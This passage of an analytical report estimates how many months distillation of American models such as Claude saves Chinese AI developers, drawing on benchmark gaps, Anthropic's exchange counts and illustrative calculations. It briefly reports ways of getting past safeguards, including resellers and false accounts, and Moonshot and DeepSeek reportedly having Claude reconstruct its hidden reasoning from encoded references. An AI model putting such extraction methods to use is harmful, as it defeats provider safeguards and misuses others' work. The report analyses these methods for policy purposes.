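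In OpenAI's experiment, exact traces kept their advantage over summaries, but the student models received only a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if the gap closes gradually as students receive more of it. Leading Chinese developers do a lot of reinforcement learning, which suggests that hiding traces would increase the computing they need more than it would reduce their models' final ability. But they are short of chips, so the extra computing could still delay them.

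These defences also have drawbacks for ordinary customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Anthropic has acknowledged complaints from many users that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad, though it was discussing safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity.

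### The gap before and after

SCSP estimated from Epoch's chart that the gap between the best American and Chinese ECI scores was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. For 2026, SCSP compares Claude Fable 5 at 163 with Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5.

The timing of the restrictions doesn't show whether they lengthened the lag. Looking only at 2025 might suggest that Anthropic's September rule tripled the gap, but the gap was down to 3 points six months after OpenAI's July 2024 block, which might suggest that blocking China helped it catch up. SCSP itself warns that benchmark data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

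Scores that Epoch AI published in December 2025 show what changed the gap between US and Chinese models that year. Each row gives the best scores as of its date.

| Date | Event | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | about 142 | 139.33 | about 3 |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 | 146.76 | 139.33 | 7.43 |
| 28 May | DeepSeek updates R1 | 146.76 | 141.75 | 5.01 |
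| 25 July | Alibaba updates Qwen3 | 147.42 | 145.26 | 2.16 |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 150.00 | 145.26 | 4.74 |
| 4 September | Anthropic announces its ownership rule | 150.00 | 145.26 | 4.74 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 145.28 | 8.71 |

The gap was only 5.06 points the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so that release caused most of the rise to 9 in a single day. The gap had fallen by more than five points between April and July, although nobody had made American models easier to get.

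The record Chinese score rose by six points between January and July 2025, then by only 0.02 points in the rest of the year. One would expect a stall if Chinese developers had lost an important source of training data, but this one began six weeks before Anthropic announced its rule. Any models released soon after the rule would also have been trained mostly before it.

It's fairer to compare gaps at the same point in the release cycle, such as just after a big Chinese release. In the first seven months of 2025, those gaps were about 3, 5 and 2 points, an average of 3.4. In 2026, Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6.6 points, and K3 trailed Fable 5 by 5 to 6. The average gap rose by about 2.5 points, or roughly two months of progress at the recent American pace.

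That is the best hint of a longer lag in the series, but it rests on five readings, and K3's score alone has a 90% interval about five points wide. It also depends on measuring the gap in points, and most of that gap came from the newly released Fable 5. K3's lag in time was 4.4 months, close to the shortest Epoch found for 2023 to 2025. The scores are consistent with the restrictions having added anywhere from nothing to a couple of months.

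### Why the exchange counts rose

After Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies, its counts of distillation rose from 16 million exchanges for three developers in its February 2026 post to more than 151 million for Alibaba alone in its September report. Either the rule didn't keep these companies out, or Anthropic got better at finding them.

The rule clearly did not stop all access, since the later counts cover periods more than seven months after it took effect. It stops a Chinese-owned company that signs up under its own name, but it is much less effective against resellers. Anthropic said in February that resellers replace each false account it closes.

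Detection also improved. By February Anthropic had built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts, and it was sharing information with other AI companies. Anthropic hasn't published a count from before the rule, so outsiders can't tell whether distillation itself grew. The rule may even have increased the count by pushing Chinese subsidiaries from accounts in their own names to resellers, where Anthropic was looking for distillation.

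Whichever explanation accounts for more of the rise, Chinese developers could still get a great deal of text from Claude in mid-2026. A lag that stayed the same after September 2025 is therefore weak evidence that distillation doesn't matter.

### When an effect could show

The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November look like a better test, because they may have stopped most extraction of reasoning. But by early December, less than two months had passed since Anthropic's announcement. If a developer needs three months to train a model and one to test and release it, the first model trained entirely after 12 October would come out in February 2027. Even that model could be trained on reasoning traces the developer had already stored. Those traces will become less useful as frontier models improve, so the effect should grow over several releases.

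Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 were released by the end of October, too early to test the new defences. Both reportedly benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI extracted in more than half of its test attacks. Their successors will provide better evidence because developers will have to train them using better-protected models, other teacher models or stored text.

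The most direct sign of an effect so far is the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model. The claim that safeguards helped to delay it comes from one unnamed person, but Z.ai used Claude heavily and tried to distil Fable 5. The timing is also plausible, because Anthropic had been introducing its new methods for some months before it announced them. Other causes may have contributed, such as tighter chip controls, which were hurting Chinese developers in the same period. A delay at Z.ai also wouldn't change the national lag if another Chinese company stayed ahead of it.

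Waiting for more releases would help, but slowly. Suppose the gap just after a big Chinese release varies with a standard deviation of s points for reasons unrelated to access, and that losing access widens it by d points. For the difference between the averages before and after to be twice its standard error, one needs about

n = 8s² / d²

releases on each side. If s is 2 points, an effect of three months, or 3.5 points at the current American pace, needs three releases before and three after. An effect of one month needs 24 on each side. China produced three substantial new records in 2025, so at that rate it would take about a year after the restrictions to detect a three-month effect and eight years to detect a one-month effect. This also assumes that nothing else changes, when in fact chip supplies and the speed of American progress both will.

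### Comparing skills within the same models

Researchers could learn more by comparing different skills in the same Chinese models. Some skills depend on reasoning that American companies now protect well. For others, the finished answer contains most of what a student needs. If L is the measured lag for each kind of skill, the estimated effect is

(L after − L before) for protected skills − (L after − L before) for open skills.

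As a hypothetical example, if the lag in finding software flaws grew from six months to nine while the lag in designing web pages grew from three months to four, the estimate would be two months, the difference between the two increases. A general slowdown in China or speed-up in America would cancel out if it affected both skills equally.

Cybersecurity is a promising test case because Anthropic says Z.ai distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models, and Epoch has already measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber. If access to US models' reasoning mattered a lot, later GLM models should fall further behind on cyber than on skills that a model can learn from final answers alone.

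The main weakness of this method is that chip controls may not affect protected and other skills equally. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning takes a lot of computing power, so a chip shortage could hurt the protected skills more than the others and be mistaken for an effect of lost access. Developers will also adapt, either by putting more effort into the skills they can no longer distil or by giving up on them.

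Evaluators could also compare developers. If distillation matters, the companies that lost the most reasoning data should fall further behind than those that lost little. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many reasoning tokens each developer extracted per month, which would let evaluators check whether a sharp fall in extraction came before weaker results on held-out benchmarks. Alibaba and Xiaomi differ in far more than their use of Claude, so it would be better to compare each company's results with its own earlier trend than to compare the two companies directly.

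## How many months distillation is worth, and to which Chinese developers

Any estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag must rely on informed judgement and rough arithmetic until Chinese developers have released several models under the new restrictions. The people who know most about distillation disagree, and few give a number.

### Main reason or one factor

A US official familiar with the July talks in Chengdu told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

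The official's claim is about why the gap shrank, so it may be true even if distillation is worth fewer months than the claim seems to require. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Lambert put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The midpoints of those ranges differ by 3.5 months, so distillation could be the main reason for the drop if it contributed just under two. Its benefit would also need to have grown, because the earlier gap would already have reflected a constant benefit. Some of the 3.5 months is probably just the usual dip in the gap after a big release.

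Lambert himself is sceptical. He wrote in Interconnects in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training, or one that would be easy to measure as a time gap. In July he did give a rough figure, but only for individual skills, which is much less than the same gain on the national lag. He said that when OpenAI or Anthropic gets very good at some niche, Chinese labs can use samples of its model's work to start producing their own data, and so "gain a few months on a specific domain" (Lambert and Brand).

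The largest numerical estimate is the second-hand forecast from DeepSeek's researchers that a lag of three to six months could widen to nine months without distillation. Anthropic says distillers get capabilities in "a fraction of the time" that independent development would take, which could mean almost any saving. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in May 2026 that he had seen no good quantitative analysis of the question, and nobody appears to have published one since.

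Chinese academics think Americans overestimate the effect. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points to DeepSeek's work on model architecture and to the growing role of reinforcement learning, neither of which a developer can simply copy from a teacher model's answers. That is good evidence of independent research, but a company can invent a better architecture and still save months on data by distilling. The same article predicts that American restrictions will cause a sudden rise in costs late in training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. That concession is worth taking seriously because the article otherwise plays down distillation.

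Interconnected expects a complete cut-off to be a "temporary setback" for the labs that rely on distillation. It argues that China lacks a data industry mainly because demand has been weak, and that such a business is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese data companies, though they had no figures.

### A low case and a high case

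We can roughly bound the time distillation saves. If it brings some skills forward by t months, and those skills account for a share f of the progress that the ECI measures, the overall lag falls by about f × t months.

The low and high cases both start from Epoch AI's average measured lag of seven months. In the low case, the developer already has a strong model that can write and check most of its training examples. Using American outputs saves it a month of data building on half of the relevant progress. In the high case, the developer's model almost never succeeds at the new tasks, so reinforcement learning can't get started. Without a teacher model, the developer has to wait eight months for a better base model, and three quarters of the relevant progress depends on learning tasks like these.

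| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Months saved on each affected skill (t) | 1 | 8 |
| Share of progress affected (f) | 50% | 75% |
| Reduction in the lag | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| Counterfactual lag | 7.5 months | 13 months |

These inputs are invented, so the result is an illustration, not an estimate. The low case may be too low, because finding or creating effective training data is a major part of frontier research, as Toner told the Senate. The high case depends on a strong assumption, that a leading developer would be stuck on most of the recent frontier advances.

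Another approach starts from computing. Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving on three main pieces of evidence:

- When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, they reached their scores on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining computing than usual. On maths problems the saving was far larger.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the recipe, so Epoch treats this as an upper bound.
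- OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

If the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, a saving by a factor of k is worth

12 · ln k / ln 4 months.

A threefold saving would be worth 9.5 months, more than the high case, but that figure compares distillation with no distillation at all. OpenAI distilled its mini models from its own larger ones, and DeepSeek distilled from its own R1, so neither company needed a competitor's outputs. The counterfactual lag depends on how much more a Chinese developer saves with an American teacher model than with its own models or open ones. The savings below are again hypothetical.

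| Computing saved with American teachers | Computing saved with other teachers | Extra saving | Worth in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | none | 3× | 9.5 |
| 3× | 1.5× | 2× | 6.0 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 1.2× | 1.6 |

How many months distillation is worth depends mostly on the quality of the alternative teacher models, which have improved a lot. In late 2024, a Chinese developer that wanted examples of long reasoning had few alternatives to o1. By mid-2026, it could use R1's successors, GLM-5.2, or its own previous model. The last row therefore looks more accurate than the first for the leading developers.

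A reduction of one to four months in the national lag seems more likely than either extreme, though this estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. The lower end fits Lambert's view. The upper end overlaps with the forecast from DeepSeek's researchers, who may know more but whose reasoning nobody outside the company has seen.

### Traffic and the standing of the models

If distillation were the main source of Chinese developers' progress, one might expect those that distilled most to have the best models. The table compares Anthropic's counts with the tiers that Lambert and Brand gave developers of open models in July 2026.

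| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Average per day, September report | Standing in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 250,000 | frontier |
| Z.ai | no count | 200,000 | frontier |
| Alibaba | no count | 1.6 million | close competitor |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 860,000 | close competitor |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | possible close competitor by the end of the year |

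The two developers in the top tier sent Claude far fewer requests per day than the two just behind them, but that doesn't mean distillation is useless. A company that has fallen behind has more reason to distil, and most of the September traffic came too late to affect the models that Lambert and Brand ranked. Anthropic's counts also cover only Claude, so they wouldn't include the billions of tokens that the NSA, CISA and FBI say Z.ai had taken from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

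Timing is less of a problem for the February counts, because several of these companies released major models in the following months. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, but its models ranked lower. Moonshot had about 23 times as many as DeepSeek, and its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 on the ECI that spring, compared with 149.24 for DeepSeek's next major model, V4. That difference is about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Even if all of the difference came from Claude, which is very unlikely, the extra 3.25 million exchanges would have put Moonshot only about two months further ahead of DeepSeek.

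Sokhansanj cites DeepSeek's small number of exchanges with Claude in asking whether distillation advances models near the frontier or mostly helps smaller ones, and suggests that CAISI study the question. DeepSeek evidently didn't need millions of exchanges with Claude to build a strong model, but it may have used OpenAI's models instead. Also, 150,000 well-chosen examples could be a substantial addition to a fine-tuning set, since DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on only 800,000.

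DeepSeek's later use of Claude is a better test of how much distillation helps. DeepSeek had 150,000 exchanges with Claude in the February report, and more than that every day for two weeks in July. If training on Claude's outputs helps a lot, DeepSeek's next large model should narrow the gap with Moonshot's, unless Moonshot increased its own use just as much.

### Agentic coding and other targets

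The benefit of distillation probably varies more between skills than between companies. Anthropic's reports on MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba all list agentic work and coding among the main targets. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Claude Opus 4.6 handled long agentic tasks in a well-rounded way that no other model quite matched in February, which made its outputs unusually worth copying. He expected that advantage to shrink within months as other models improved and distillers had more of them to choose from. If he's right, distillation saves the most time just after an American company pulls ahead in a skill.

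scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unusual acceleration in Chinese scores. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. That roughly matches the agencies' dates for distillation by Alibaba and MiniMax. But the record Chinese score on the ECI barely moved in the last five months of 2025, so the acceleration wasn't general.

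Using trend lines, scaling01 put China's lag in July 2026 at 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, while the ECI covers a broader mix. The difference may be informative, since a lag about three months shorter in the skills that distillers targeted is roughly what we would expect from Lambert's remark.

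Distillation isn't the only possible cause. The skills in the Artificial Analysis index are also publicly visible, well suited to reinforcement learning and valuable to customers, so developers would have worked hard on them anyway. For example, scaling01 found K3 level with Fable 5 at optimising GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. Anthropic says Alibaba targeted kernel development, but companies short of chips also have a strong reason to become good at it on their own.

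Z.ai's attempt to copy cyber skills is more discouraging for distillers. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges, had another American company's best model solve them and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Even after this determined effort at one skill, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber, though it might have been further behind without the campaign.

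### What Kimi K3 could have learned from Fable 5

The agencies say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is one of the few claims about distillation whose timing can be checked. The dates for Fable 5 come from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported K3's release on 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before K3's release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 | 49 |
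| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 37 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 | 34 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | 15 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 | 0 |

Customers could therefore use Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3 came out. Moonshot employee Randy Xian mocked the accusation by joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian's count leaves out the three days in June. Moonshot also would not have needed Fable's outputs from the start of training, because a developer can add a teacher model's answers near the end.

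Pretraining is easy to rule out. DeepSeek needed about 54 days to pretrain V3, and K3 has four times as many parameters, so Moonshot had almost certainly finished most of that work before 9 June. K3's new architecture must also predate Fable 5. Moonshot says that the architecture, together with better training and data recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. (The "data recipes" could include text from older American models.)

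Fine-tuning is harder to rule out. If Moonshot had sent Fable 5 a tenth of its average daily Claude traffic during the three days in June, it would have received 75,000 answers. At 5,000 output tokens each and Fable's price of $50 per million, these would have cost about $19,000. Moonshot would then have had 34 days for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and testing. Brand says Z.ai now releases a new GLM every month or two, so a fast team might just be able to finish in that time.

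Answers collected after 1 July would have been much less useful. Fine-tuning on them could take only days, but fine-tuning after reinforcement learning risks undoing some of what the model has learned, and repeating the reinforcement learning would take longer. Moonshot might still have used Fable 5 to grade answers or fix particular weaknesses. Some of its requests may also have been ordinary testing, since its launch table compares K3 with Fable 5 on 35 benchmarks.

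Anthropic's own records fit the agencies' claim poorly. Its September report describes only one attempt to distil Fable 5, by Z.ai, and the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude went to Opus models. Anthropic could have missed some traffic, and the agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks. But Opus would have been a much more practical teacher model for K3, since Moonshot could use some version of it throughout K3's development.

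K3 may therefore have gained something from American models but very little from Fable 5. Lambert thinks distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". K3's ECI score also shows no sign of a sudden boost, since it falls on the Chinese trend line that thezvi pointed out. That trend may itself include years of distillation, so the score is evidence against a special contribution from Fable 5 but not against a steady one from older models.

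### Followers and leaders

Following developers should gain more months from a teacher than leading developers do, because they are usually closer to the high case above. Lambert wrote in February that distillation can bring massive improvements in a skill when a lab lacks a full training pipeline for it. Followers lack full pipelines for more skills than leaders do.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation were enough, everyone could easily catch up with GLM or K3 by training on their outputs, but nobody has done that with fine-tuning alone. This is a good argument that distillation isn't sufficient, though distillation could still save a capable team months.

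The best evidence that the leading Chinese developers also benefit from distillation is the effort they put into it. Claude returns an encoded reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek both saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the complete reasoning. Tokens are cheap, but engineers who can build a system like that are scarce and could have been doing other work. Their managers presumably expected more than a few days' benefit.

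Interconnected expected Alibaba to need distillation less than independent companies do, but Anthropic has since attributed more exchanges with Claude to Alibaba than to any other developer. Alibaba evidently still wanted Claude's reasoning despite having plenty of data.

K3's supporters draw the opposite lesson from its results. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had just overtaken Fable 5 on one of Arena's coding leaderboards, which copying Fable 5 alone wouldn't explain. But thezvi still estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the frontier overall, with a median guess of six, and thought the gap was smaller in post-training. A teacher model's outputs help most in post-training, so we would expect this pattern if distillation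 had helped a leading developer, but a shortage of chips for pretraining would also produce it.

Followers also have a substitute for American models that leaders lack. Once Moonshot releases the weights of a Kimi model, a weaker Chinese developer can run it on its own machines and collect complete reasoning traces, subject to the licence. If that developer lost access to Claude, it would lose only the difference between Claude and Kimi as teachers, which may be small for skills it is still far from mastering. Moonshot has no stronger Chinese model to use instead. Followers probably gain more from distillation overall, but much of that gain doesn't have to come directly from American models. The leaders' smaller gain is harder to replace when an American company is first to develop a new skill, and it is the gain that changes the national lag.
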